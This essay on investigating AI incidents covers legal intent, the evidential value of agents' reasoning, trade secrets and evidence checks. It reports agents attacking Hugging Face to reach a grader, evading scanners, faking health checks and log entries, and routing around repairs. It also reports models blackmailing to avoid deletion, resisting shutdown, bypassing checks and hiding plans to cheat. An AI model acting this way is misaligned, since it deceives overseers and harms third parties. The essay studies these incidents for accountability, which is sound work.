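Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that the law can do without tests of intent for AI systems. They hold that current AI systems do not have intentions in the way that people do. Since many laws make liability depend on a state of mind, a company might escape liability by using software to do something that would be unlawful if an employee did it deliberately.

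Ayres and Balkin propose two ways for the law to address the problem of intent in AI programs. It could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. It could also hold the people who design, train and use the program to objective standards, such as reasonable care. Courts ask what a human defendant actually thought partly to protect people's freedom, for instance so that fear of a lawsuit does not stop them from speaking. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no such freedom to protect.

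Under their approach, the question in the Hugging Face case would be whether OpenAI took reasonable care when it built the test environment, trained the agents and restarted the run. Investigators could answer most of that from documents. In the port case, the law would presume that the agent intended the vaccines to spoil if spoilage was a foreseeable result of cancelling a refrigerated shipment. Under the formal definitions, the spoilage is a side effect.

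*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) proposes a set of factors for deciding when the law should, for a specific purpose, treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Such treatment would not make the system a legal person. The paper draws on experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies.

Ayres and Balkin's approach seems more practical for compensation, because Hugging Face's losses are the same whatever the agents intended. It is less useful to engineers, because if the law presumes that a model intended every foreseeable harm, they cannot use a finding of intent to determine whether the model misread or ignored its instructions.

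### What written reasoning can prove

A transcript often contains a running account of how the agent decided what to do, which crash investigators rarely have. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." If the reasoning can be trusted, that agent knew it was exceeding its instructions.

Researchers already use agents' reasoning in this way. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, researchers first checked that the user's request was realistic and did not force the agent to do harm. They then read the agent's reasoning to judge whether the agent had aimed at the harm or made a mistake while pursuing a harmless goal.

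But models don't always disclose what influenced their answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers slipped hints into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. An investigator who finds no harmful motive in a transcript therefore can't conclude that there was none.

A model may also state a motive that had little effect on what it did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes experiments in which models that faced deletion blackmailed people. Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation in the models' reasoning had a negligible effect on how often they resorted to blackmail. When Hopman and colleagues removed an instruction to consider how the situation affected the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals, the blackmail rate of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 86 to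 18 per cent. Someone who had read only the transcripts would probably have blamed a desire to survive and missed the instruction.

Training can make the reasoning even less reliable. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing that it planned to cheat, it learned to keep cheating without writing down the plan. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning itself, which may be why agents that faked the output of their commands showed no sign of trying to fake their reasoning. This practice makes the Hugging Face transcripts more credible, but outsiders would need the training records to confirm that OpenAI followed it.

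An AI agent's written reasoning is probably better evidence of its knowledge than of its motive. If an agent writes that a server is off limits and then accesses it, the agent had registered the restriction, whether or not it gave its real reason for going ahead. Investigators can use the reasoning mainly to identify possible motives, which they can then test in other ways.

### Concealment and persistence

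An agent that hides what it is doing has probably recognised that somebody would object. METR found that agents frequently reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both Hugging Face and OpenAI. One planned to disguise a database credential because a scanner had rejected a file that contained it. Agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. Across all the transcripts, METR found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task.

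Getting past a scanner is weaker evidence of intent than it looks, because the agent may treat the scanner as another technical obstacle. METR described the evasion it saw as fairly short-sighted, usually aimed at whatever blocked the agent's next step.

Persistence helps distinguish goal-directed behaviour from a mistake. A confused agent may give up or try something unrelated when its route is blocked, while an agent with a goal looks for another way to reach the same result. When Hugging Face's defences rejected the agents' connections, some agents tried to find internet addresses that would look like those of home users. This persistence shows that the agents were trying to get something from Hugging Face, but it doesn't show what they were trying to get.

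The agents also gave up some routes voluntarily. One had found email credentials on a hacked machine and asked on the message board whether it should email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system), and the first agent complied. The agents were evidently aware of rules, since they debated the ethics of sending an email even while using stolen credentials.

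Investigators can also check whether many runs go wrong in the same way. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) separates a model's systematic errors from its random ones to see whether it pursues a wrong goal or merely acts incoherently. Nearly all the agents that had been on the message board for some time joined the attack, which looks systematic. But they were reading one another's messages, so their joining is much weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions.

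### A test for confusion

*Model Incrimination* argues that harmful behaviour alone cannot show that a model is misaligned, because confusion can lead to the same action. Researchers therefore have to think of rival explanations and find a test for which those explanations predict different results. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes an experiment on Kimi K2 Thinking that illustrates this method.

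The researchers told the model to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit its changes (save them to the project's official history). The check looked for type errors, places where the code handles the wrong kind of data. The library already had a great many of these, so the check blocked the commit. The model could either fix them all or violate its instructions by bypassing the check. It bypassed the check in 13 per cent of runs. Its reasoning often included remarks that fixing the errors would be a lot of work.

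The researchers tested three explanations:

- Confusion: the model may have thought that it was not supposed to fix the errors. If so, it should sometimes have given that advice when asked about the same situation in the third person. It never did.
- Laziness: the model may have wanted to avoid the work. If so, it should have cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate fell smoothly as the researchers removed errors.
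- Deliberate defiance: the model may have known that the developer would disapprove, and gone ahead. If so, it might have tried to cover its tracks. The researchers let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, but it did not choose the narrow review more often after cheating than after honest work.

They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment. The results on confusion and laziness are fairly convincing, because they tested each explanation with a prediction that could have failed. The result on defiance is weaker, because the model may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice of review, or been willing to cut a corner but not to hide it.

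Changing one condition can also reveal a less obvious motive. In a whistleblowing experiment, Aditya and Gerson changed only the recipient of the disclosure. The model disclosed wrongdoing to the board in 88 per cent of runs, to a reporter in 29 per cent, to a regulator in 23 per cent and to landlords in 11 per cent. If ethics were the only motive, the rates would have been more consistent, so the recipient's financial stake in the company apparently mattered. Changing the country from Myanmar to Sweden had no effect until the researchers removed several stronger motives, so investigators who change one thing at a time can miss a real influence.

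A result for one model may not hold for another. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that some models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped resisting once the instructions made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, which suggests the model had been confused. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports that clearer instructions also reduced resistance in OpenAI's reasoning models, but often did not end it. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* found large differences between thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials.

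### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

METR concluded, largely from the agents' written reasoning, that they mainly wanted to understand the automated grader. It had AI agents sort the reasons given by the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the grader or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials. The grader was the main motive for about 60 per cent, and solutions or records for roughly 30 per cent. METR had no time to inspect these classifications in detail and thought the two main motives were often hard to tell apart.

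Those figures alone would not persuade a sceptic, but the agents' behaviour also supports METR's reading. The incident itself served as part of the behavioural test, because the agents had been able to produce the correct answers for days before the attack and did not need to attack anyone to get them. Some may still have wanted an example of a legitimate solution to imitate.

Another episode is more ambiguous. The agent that coordinated much of the cheating sent others to check whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to hack, hoping this would let them substitute easier ones. They found no connection, and the coordinating agent then seemed to lose interest in the attack. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so METR could not rule out that it had run out of budget.

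A proper test would give a new group of agents the grader's source code from the start. If few of them then attacked Hugging Face, that would strongly support METR's reading. If most still did, they must have had another goal as well. Nobody can run this test on the main model while OpenAI keeps it inaccessible.

### "Deceptive" in state law

The reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois depend partly on whether a model used "deceptive techniques" against its developer. Under the formal definitions, the agents could intend to deceive a grader that was never switched on, because intention depends on what they believed. Establishing that intent would not establish whether they subverted any monitoring.

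METR also found agents reasoning about how to fake health checks run by OpenAI's infrastructure. This may matter more because, if the agents succeeded, they deceived part of the company's real systems. A lawyer could still object that misleading software is not the same as deceiving the developer, especially as the agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people.

Courts could avoid some of the difficulty of establishing intent by interpreting deception objectively, in the spirit of Ayres and Balkin, and asking whether the technique would have misled a reasonable observer. Arnold and Llerena propose a simpler solution that seems right for a reporting law, making deception sufficient but not necessary to trigger a report.

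### Whether a safety inquiry needs a finding of intent

Many measures that would prevent a recurrence work regardless of whether intent can be established. OpenAI can isolate its tests better, remove impossible tasks and respond faster to alerts without knowing why the agents attacked. A finding of intent could also make other countries less willing to accept an inquiry, because it would rest on a disputed theory of what AI systems are. The NTSB's report on EgyptAir 990 attributed the crash to the pilot's control inputs without determining why he made them.

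Intent matters because some remedies work only if the behaviour was a mistake. If a model deleted the code meant to monitor it because it was confused, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. If the model was trying to escape oversight, it will look for a way round the filter, and the developer will need stronger and more expensive safeguards.

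OpenAI repaired its internal service in early July, but new agents got around the repairs within about a day of the restart because they were looking for any route that worked.

Investigators could have reached that conclusion without deciding whether the agents had intentions in any deeper sense. In a safety inquiry, they can leave that question to courts and philosophers, but they must establish whether the behaviour was directed at a goal, and so whether it is likely to recur by another route. They can report this as a measurement, such as how often the agents found a new way out after someone closed the old one. Other countries could check such a figure more easily than a judgement about the model's state of mind.

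Investigators will sometimes be unable to tell whether an AI system acted with intent. Aditya and Gerson suggested that confusion explained the behaviour of OpenAI's o3 model in one experiment, but later cautioned that this explanation, though it fitted the evidence, was "far from conclusive". A developer that wrongly treats confusion as goal-directed behaviour spends too much on safeguards, while one that makes the opposite mistake leaves other people exposed to the next attack. Where the possible harm is serious, investigators should therefore recommend the stronger safeguards and admit that the motive is unknown.

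## What an inquiry may keep secret

Investigators can't report how often agents found a new way round a safeguard without publishing figures that the developer may want to keep confidential. Developers call many things confidential, from the model itself to an email in which an engineer objected to a test. A leaked model could harm thousands of people, but the email would mainly help someone suing the company.

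### Six kinds of secret

| Kind | Examples | Who is harmed by disclosure | Whose access causes the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The model's architecture (how its layers fit together), training methods, choice of data | The developer, if a competitor learns them | The public's, or that of a foreign state which passes them to its own companies |
| Weights | The model file | The developer, and anyone attacked with a stolen copy | Anyone's who holds a copy, including investigators |
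| Details that would help an attacker | An unrepaired security flaw, a way round a model's safeguards | The next victims | The public's, or that of a foreign state that might use them |
| Personal data | A user's conversations or login details | The people concerned | Mainly the public's, but also that of investigators who don't need the data |
| State secrets | Classified radar data, tests of a model's military uses | The state that holds them | A foreign state's, and sometimes that of investigators without security clearance |
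| What witnesses say | Interviews with staff, voices in a cockpit | The witness, and perhaps later investigations | That of employers, courts and the public |

An inquiry can show most trade secrets to its own investigators at little risk, provided they are barred from publishing them or going straight to work for a competitor. Sharing the model's weights is riskier because any copy is dangerous, even if the investigator holding it is honest, since it could leak from a badly secured laptop.

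Details that would help an attacker often become harmless with time. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it, and an inquiry could likewise wait for a repair before publishing such details. A way round a model's safeguards may stay dangerous for longer, since it can work on other companies' models too. Developers already share some of this information. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes an agreement between companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, although it found the details of how they use it unclear. A company that can show a flaw to its competitors can hardly argue that an official investigator should never see it.

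One document can contain several kinds of secret. A transcript from the Hugging Face attack might include a user's stolen login details, details of an unfixed flaw and OpenAI's test methods, along with the agent's reasoning about why it joined. Withholding the whole transcript would also hide that reasoning, so investigators should decide what to withhold passage by passage.

### What trade-secret law allows

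Article 39 of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, protects information that meets three conditions:

- It is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information don't generally know it or have easy access to it.
- It has commercial value because it is secret.
- Whoever lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 uses the same three conditions. The weights of a closed model clearly meet them. A collection of training data can also qualify even if every page in it is public, because the combination may be secret. The second condition, commercial value, should exclude much of what companies would like to hide. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let a test run continue would be of little use to a competitor, so it would be hard to call a trade secret. A company might still try,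 because the directive's introduction describes commercial value broadly enough to cover information whose disclosure would harm the company's business or financial interests.

Even a real trade secret does not entitle a company to refuse an investigator who has legal powers. Kilic (2024), in *Into Uncharted Waters*, explains that American negotiators tried and failed to have TRIPS recognise trade secrets as property. TRIPS only requires governments to offer remedies against dishonest commercial practices, and an official who demands evidence under a statute is not engaged in one. The EU directive also leaves in place any law that requires companies, in the public interest, to disclose trade secrets to authorities or the public.

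Kilic argues that the law protects AI companies too much, because it has become easier to claim a trade secret and harder to dispute the claim. She proposes clear public-interest exceptions. These would probably matter most to investigators without legal powers, such as METR, and to foreign officials whose powers end at their own border.

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets officials see trade secrets but requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to keep trade secrets and source code confidential. They may request only the data they strictly need, and they must secure it and delete it as soon as it has served its purpose. Deletion reduces the risk of a leak but makes findings harder to check, because the evidence might no longer exist if, for example, Kenya challenged a conclusion of the AI Office two years later.

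In the United States, federal law lets the NTSB give trade secrets to other federal agencies and to the responsible committees of Congress, and disclose them in court under an order that keeps them confidential. The NTSB may also disclose them to the public to protect health and safety. The company normally gets notice and a chance to comment first, unless the delay would be dangerous. The Board makes the final decision, whereas OpenAI made the final decision on what METR could publish. The law does not list foreign governments as recipients, but their representatives can see evidence when they take part in an NTSB investigation under Annex 13.

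### Export controls and source code

A developer might also say that export law stops it from showing its weights to foreigners, but the United States has dropped its export control on weights. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, formally rescinded it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that this removed the control on weights, ECCN 4E091.

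The United States no longer has an export control specifically for model weights. General restrictions still apply, for instance to exports that the sender knows will support weapons of mass destruction, and the government could introduce a new control. But a developer could not cite the old control as a reason for refusing to let Kenyan investigators examine an ordinary commercial model.

The November rule may also hinder foreign inquiries by restricting access to chips. According to Morrison Foerster, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries, but excludes companies headquartered in the United States. In the port example, Brazilian investigators who wanted to rerun a large model on their own machines might need American permission to buy the chips.

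Some trade agreements restrict demands for source code. The CPTPP, an agreement among Pacific countries and the United Kingdom, bars a member from demanding the source code of mass-market software as a condition of its import, sale or use. The 2020 agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has a broader ban that also covers algorithms expressed in the code, but it lets a regulatory body or court require a company to preserve its code and make it available for a specific investigation or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. The EU's agreement with the United Kingdom makes exceptions for courts, competition authorities, and regulators who protect the safety of users online.

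Trade-agreement clauses that protect source code are a smaller obstacle to an inquiry than they first appear. A model's weights are probably not source code, because programmers don't write them, although the software that ran the training is. The CPTPP has no explicit exception for investigations, but it restricts demands for source code made as a condition of sale, and a request made after an accident is not obviously such a demand. A law that made every foreign developer deposit its code in advance would be much harder to defend.

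The exceptions mention regulators and courts, but a safety investigation body is deliberately neither. A developer could argue that the exceptions don't cover an AI version of the NTSB, so any country that sets one up, or any treaty that gives it work abroad, should state explicitly that they do.

### What aviation protects

Annex 13, published as ICAO's *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), gives special protection to what people say. The investigating state may not release the following records for any purpose other than an accident investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the damage (5.12):

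- cockpit voice and image recordings, and transcripts of them
- statements that people gave to the investigators
- communications between people who were operating the aircraft
- medical or private information
- recordings from air traffic control
- the investigators' own analysis and opinions, and the draft report

The final report may quote these records only where they are relevant to the analysis, and the investigators may not name the people involved. States must also keep cockpit audio from the public.

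Appendix 2 explains how the authority should decide. Suppose a prosecutor wants the statement a mechanic gave to investigators. The authority, which may be a court, first asks whether the case depends on a disputed fact that nobody can establish without the statement. If the maintenance records establish that fact, the authority refuses the request. If they don't, it weighs the benefit of disclosure against the likely effect on this investigation and later ones, at home and abroad.

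The authority must consider, among other factors, why the prosecutor wants the statement, whether the mechanic consents, whether someone could remove the names, and whether safeguards would stop the statement spreading further. An urgent threat to life favours disclosure. Signs of gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal intent, which the appendix also lists, presumably do too. ICAO does not say how much weight each factor should have, so two countries could reach opposite decisions about the same statement. ICAO recommends that the authority record its reasons, and that states agree on limits to disclosure before they exchange evidence.

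The Annex does not prevent access to ordinary documents. States must direct requests for records held by the investigators to the original source, if there is one (5.12.4). A court can therefore get the maintenance log from the airline even though the investigators hold a copy.

By the same rule, an OpenAI engineer's interview about the breach would deserve protection, but the engineer's emails from before the breach would not. An agent's transcript is a harder case because it resembles a cockpit recording. ICAO justifies protecting cockpit recordings partly by the crew's privacy at work, which doesn't apply to an agent. Investigators can remove any personal data or trade secrets from a transcript without protecting the whole transcript. Without that protection, developers might keep fewer transcripts, but a duty to preserve them would solve that problem better than secrecy.

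### The candour argument

The usual case for protecting witnesses has three premises:

1. People speak fully to investigators only if the law protects what they say.
2. Investigators who hear more reach better findings.
3. Better findings prevent later harm.

ICAO says that unnecessary disclosure "may mean" that people stop speaking openly to investigators, and that it is "likely" to make them reluctant to cooperate. The best-known evidence comes from Denmark, which in 2001 promised air traffic controllers confidentiality and freedom from punishment if they reported their own mistakes. Naviair, the company that employs them, counted 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. But Denmark also made reporting compulsory, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the protection. The result also may not apply to witnesses after a fatal crash, who have more to fear than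 a controller reporting a near miss.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach is a test case for an inquiry with almost no confidentiality protection. In a letter on 3 August 2026, fifteen state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including everything about its internal investigation and any complaints about safeguards in testing (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They warned that a court could penalise the company if it did not.

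Alabama then issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). This was therefore an enforcement action, not a safety investigation. The sixteen requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) go far beyond the breach. Request 8 seeks the identity of every employee, officer or agent who has raised "any concern or complaint" about the safety or security of any model testing, and the subpoena defines "identify" to include a home or business address, a telephone number and an email address. Request 8 has no date limit, as The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* points out. Request 9 seeks the related documents.

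Request 7 seeks all materials relating to the unreleased model that took part in the attack, which, read literally, could include its weights. The instructions let OpenAI redact passages covered by legal privilege but otherwise require complete documents, on disc or an external hard drive. Alabama's lawyers probably had documents in mind and might well agree to a narrower request. But if the weights were handed over, a consumer protection office would have to guard an extremely dangerous file.

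A researcher who has warned colleagues about a test might not mind Alabama knowing. The fifteen attorneys general had also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. OpenAI has more reason to worry, because a written warning could help prove that it knew the risk. Managers who want to avoid creating such evidence may encourage people to raise concerns by phone. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), expected Alabama to share OpenAI's answers with other states while looking for grounds for a legal claim.

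Yet the threat of legal action did not silence OpenAI. Its researchers answered METR's questions during an inquiry that continued after the August letter. On the day Alabama announced its subpoena, OpenAI promised to give governments a technical report and publish its findings, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). The report that followed included the embarrassing account of 27 June. The first premise is therefore too strong. People sometimes speak without legal protection, though outsiders cannot tell what they left out. It is more plausible that some people say more when the law protects them.

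The second premise holds best for knowledge that exists mainly in people's heads. METR learned from a researcher, not from the transcripts, that the agents had been trained to collaborate. Logs can show that the on-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, but probably not everything they believed at the time. A protected statement can still be false, and a witness may use the protection to blame a colleague. Investigators therefore still have to check statements against the records, and a law can protect honest admissions while punishing lies.

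The third premise fails when nobody acts on the findings. After the Lion Air crash, investigators soon knew what the flight-control software had done, but the 737 MAX kept flying until the Ethiopian crash. GovAI recommends that developers make plans to fix their failures, that somebody check whether they have done so, and that the lessons reach the whole industry. The last recommendation limits how much an inquiry can keep secret, because a confidential finding can help only the company that had the accident.

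### The claims of victims and courts

Even if all three premises were true, other people would still have a claim to the evidence. The owner of the spoiled vaccines needs proof to recover the loss. A defendant may need a protected statement to show that somebody else was responsible. The public also has an interest. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird complained that OpenAI had been vague about the breach and that this had led to distrust.

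The Annex answers that courts can usually get the facts elsewhere. This works better within one country than across several. The Kenyan owner of the vaccines would have to seek the developer's records through American courts and pay American legal fees, even though investigators in Nairobi might already have copies.

Appendix 2 suggests a compromise in which states let courts use the facts in a final report but not its analysis, conclusions or recommendations. For AI incidents, this seems better than the American ban on using any part of an NTSB report, because foreign victims often have no other practical way to get the facts. Witnesses would keep most of their protection, since investigators can report what happened without naming who admitted it.

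### Safe harbours

Protection for witnesses begins once there is an inquiry, while a safe harbour is meant to ensure that somebody learns of the incident in the first place. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. If the scheme is voluntary, the paper suggests that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith.

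By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a framework for governing advanced AI, treats liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the framework's backstop. If a company could escape all liability by reporting promptly, it would have less reason to prevent the harm.

These positions are compatible if the safe harbour covers only the report. The law could stop anyone from using the report against the developer but leave the developer liable for damage proved by other evidence. American pilots have had limited protection of this kind since the 1970s. If they report an inadvertent violation to a system run by NASA within ten days, they can usually avoid a fine or suspension, unless the violation was criminal or caused an accident. Under a similar rule, OpenAI could have reported the message board in May without fear of a penalty, and Hugging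 Face could still have sued over what happened in July.

The purpose of a report also affects how much protection it needs. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes between sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them, and warns that mechanisms that confuse the three may do none of them well. A company that tells its competitors about a weakness has harmed nobody and can reasonably expect broad protection, but one whose agent has broken into somebody's servers should get less.

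The harder problem is that no government can promise a developer safety from all the others. California followed Alabama in serving OpenAI with a subpoena around the beginning of October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported another a month later from Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. A safe harbour granted by California would not bind Alabama, and one granted by the EU would bind neither state. A developer's lawyers will therefore advise it to write every report as though the least friendly government would read it. Countries that want candid reports about cross-border incidents will have to recognise one another's safe harbours, much as the members of ICAO protect one another's witnesses.

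### A test for redactions

A developer that wants to remove a passage from a report should first have to say which kind of secret it contains and who would be harmed by its publication. This rules out redactions whose only purpose is to avoid embarrassment. But a redaction can be fully justified and still leave readers unable to check the finding. Investigators should therefore ask two further questions about each one:

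1. Does it remove a premise of the finding?
2. If so, could a neutral person confirm the premise without anyone publishing the passage?

Suppose investigators of the port incident conclude that training taught the agent to use other people's passwords. They base this on three premises: the agent used stolen passwords in some training runs, those runs earned higher rewards than comparable ones, and a version of the model retrained without those runs uses stolen passwords much less often. The developer asks for five redactions.

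| Proposed redaction | Does it remove a premise? | Could a neutral person confirm it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked password | No, readers need to know only that the agent used it | Not needed | Redact |
| The names of the training staff | No | Not needed | Redact, but state their roles |
| The formula for calculating rewards | Yes, readers can't check which runs earned more | Yes, by comparing the scores | Redact, and publish the confirmation |
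| How often each version used stolen passwords | Yes | Yes, but the two rates reveal almost nothing about how to build the model | Publish |
| The training runs themselves, which the developer will show to nobody outside | Yes | No | Drop the finding, or present it as the developer's claim |

The fourth row shows why the two questions come second. A neutral person could confirm the rates, but the developer has no good reason to hide them, and letting everyone read the figures is better than relying on one person's assurance.

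A neutral checker needs enough expertise to understand the withheld passage and must have no stake in the result. The harmed state and the developer's state should both accept the choice of person. The checker would compare the full text with the public version and answer a specific question, such as whether the runs with stolen passwords earned more. Accredited representatives routinely do much of this in aircraft investigations. METR's assurance about the redactions in its own report was weaker because METR had negotiated them with OpenAI. An assurance from a second person who had taken no part in writing the report would be more convincing abroad.

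The same method might have settled the dispute over the classified radar data in the EgyptAir 990 case. An expert from a third country with the necessary clearance could have told both sides whether the withheld data showed anything near the aircraft, without revealing how the American radar worked.

Redactions can also mislead by removing evidence against a finding. In the port example, 40 training runs might have rewarded the use of stolen passwords while 400 penalised it. A report that left out the 400 would keep all three premises and still give readers the wrong impression. The neutral person should therefore read all the redacted passages together and check whether anything in them would change the conclusion. If so, the investigators have to publish at least its substance or withdraw the finding.

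## How investigators can examine a model without taking a copy

A model's weights are billions of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, so a neutral person can't check a model by reading it, as they could a withheld document. Investigators have to run the model, measure what happens inside it as it runs, or study the records of its runs. They can do much of this while someone else keeps custody of the model.

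### What each finding requires

Dehghantanha and Homayoun classify investigations by what the investigator can obtain. With black-box access, investigators see only the system's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds logs, instructions, stored documents and records of the tools an agent used. White-box access adds the weights, earlier saved versions of the model, the training data and the training settings. Real cases often fall between these levels, such as when investigators get the weights but not the training data.

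*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to resources other than the model, which could include staff interviews. It notes that outsiders often get only black-box access, and only if the developer agrees.

| Finding | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|
| Sequence of events | Black box and the victim's logs for what the agent did to the victim; grey box for the rest |
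| Trigger | Grey box, plus reruns of the model |
| Safeguard failure | Grey box, plus alerts, access settings and staff interviews |
| Motive | Grey box, including the agent's written reasoning, plus reruns |
| Cause in the training | White box, including training records and earlier versions, and ideally some retraining |

Only a finding about training requires white-box access. Even then, investigators need information from the training records and the model more than they need a copy of either. Dehghantanha and Homayoun define white-box access as possession of the model's internals, but an investigator can also direct tests on a model that somebody else holds. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that techniques such as tracing a behaviour to particular training examples can suggest a cause but do not prove it.

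Access to the model's internals can also strengthen a finding about motive. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the highest level, evaluators can see the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. These can help reveal when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. The developer could provide this access through secure hardware and confidentiality agreements.

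Limiting how much data investigators take away limits how much of the model they could steal. The results of 1,000 tests with yes-or-no answers fit into 125 bytes, far too little to hold the weights of a leading model, which fill several terabytes. Detailed outputs are riskier. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using scores that the public interface returned along with the text. Limiting the volume of data does little to protect trade secrets, because an investigator can remember a training method that fits into one sentence.

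### What to preserve first

Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to collect the evidence that disappears fastest first, even if more durable evidence would prove more. They rank nine layers of evidence, starting with the working memory of the AI chips, then the full text the model was processing, network traffic in transit and the memory of the host computer. Logs, document stores and the agent's saved records usually last longer, and the weights and training data last longest. Investigators who arrive a week later will find most of the first four layers gone unless somebody was already recording them.

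Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep records for investigators of the tools an agent used. These records can also go out of date quickly. The port in the example might replace its booking software within weeks.

Small omissions in the records can create a lot of work for investigators. METR's transcripts of the Hugging Face attack had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing times quickly enough. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for instance by asking the computer for the date. When METR tested the method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

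### Whether the records are complete

METR checked whether OpenAI had given it all the relevant transcripts by picking messages at random from a message board and looking for each message's author in the transcripts. Every message has an author, so if investigators can't find the author in the transcripts, some records are missing.

METR searched the roughly 285 transcripts it had at that stage for the agents behind 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and found only three. OpenAI repeated the check on about 300 messages, and its results suggested that these transcripts contained roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set of transcripts.

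METR drew 100 new messages at random and searched the larger set for the agents that wrote them. It traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and six only to an agent. It could not trace the last one. An AI agent did the searching, so some matches may be wrong.

If a share *m* of the records is missing, the chance that *n* random probes will hit at least one gap is

1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ

If 5 per cent of the activity were missing, 100 probes would have about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of detecting at least one gap. METR's single failure is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a missing share of up to about 4.7 per cent. Its conclusion that the agents in its transcripts produced "well over 95%" of the activity on the board is therefore reasonable, but 100 probes could hardly support a stronger one.

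Random probes are likely to find a large gap in the transcripts but can easily miss a small one. Suppose a company removed the three most damaging of 1,300 transcripts. If every agent wrote about the same number of messages, 100 probes would have only a 21 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them. The check also can't detect agents that never used the board. OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts, and a company in that position could remove a run from both. Investigators would do better to start from records held by somebody else. For example, they could pick random entries from Hugging Face's logs and ask OpenAI for the transcript of the agent responsible for each.

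### Whether the records are authentic

A complete set of records can still be false. An automated search found that agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of METR's transcripts. The true share was probably higher, because the search missed other falsified entries, including some by the agent that had started the message board.

The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, but by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the board. METR saw agents try to edit or delete messages and never saw one succeed, but it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy.

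Investigators can protect records against later changes with a commitment, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. For a log, the fingerprint after entry *i* can also include the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

H is the fingerprint function and eᵢ is the new entry. Changing entry 40 also changes every fingerprint after it. If an outside body receives the latest fingerprint every hour, nobody can rewrite earlier entries without being caught.

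Fingerprinting the log entries would not have stopped the agents from falsifying them, because a false entry gets a valid fingerprint too. The developer has to record the agents' actions from outside the environment they can control, and investigators have to compare that record with the victim's logs.

### Supervised work on the developer's premises

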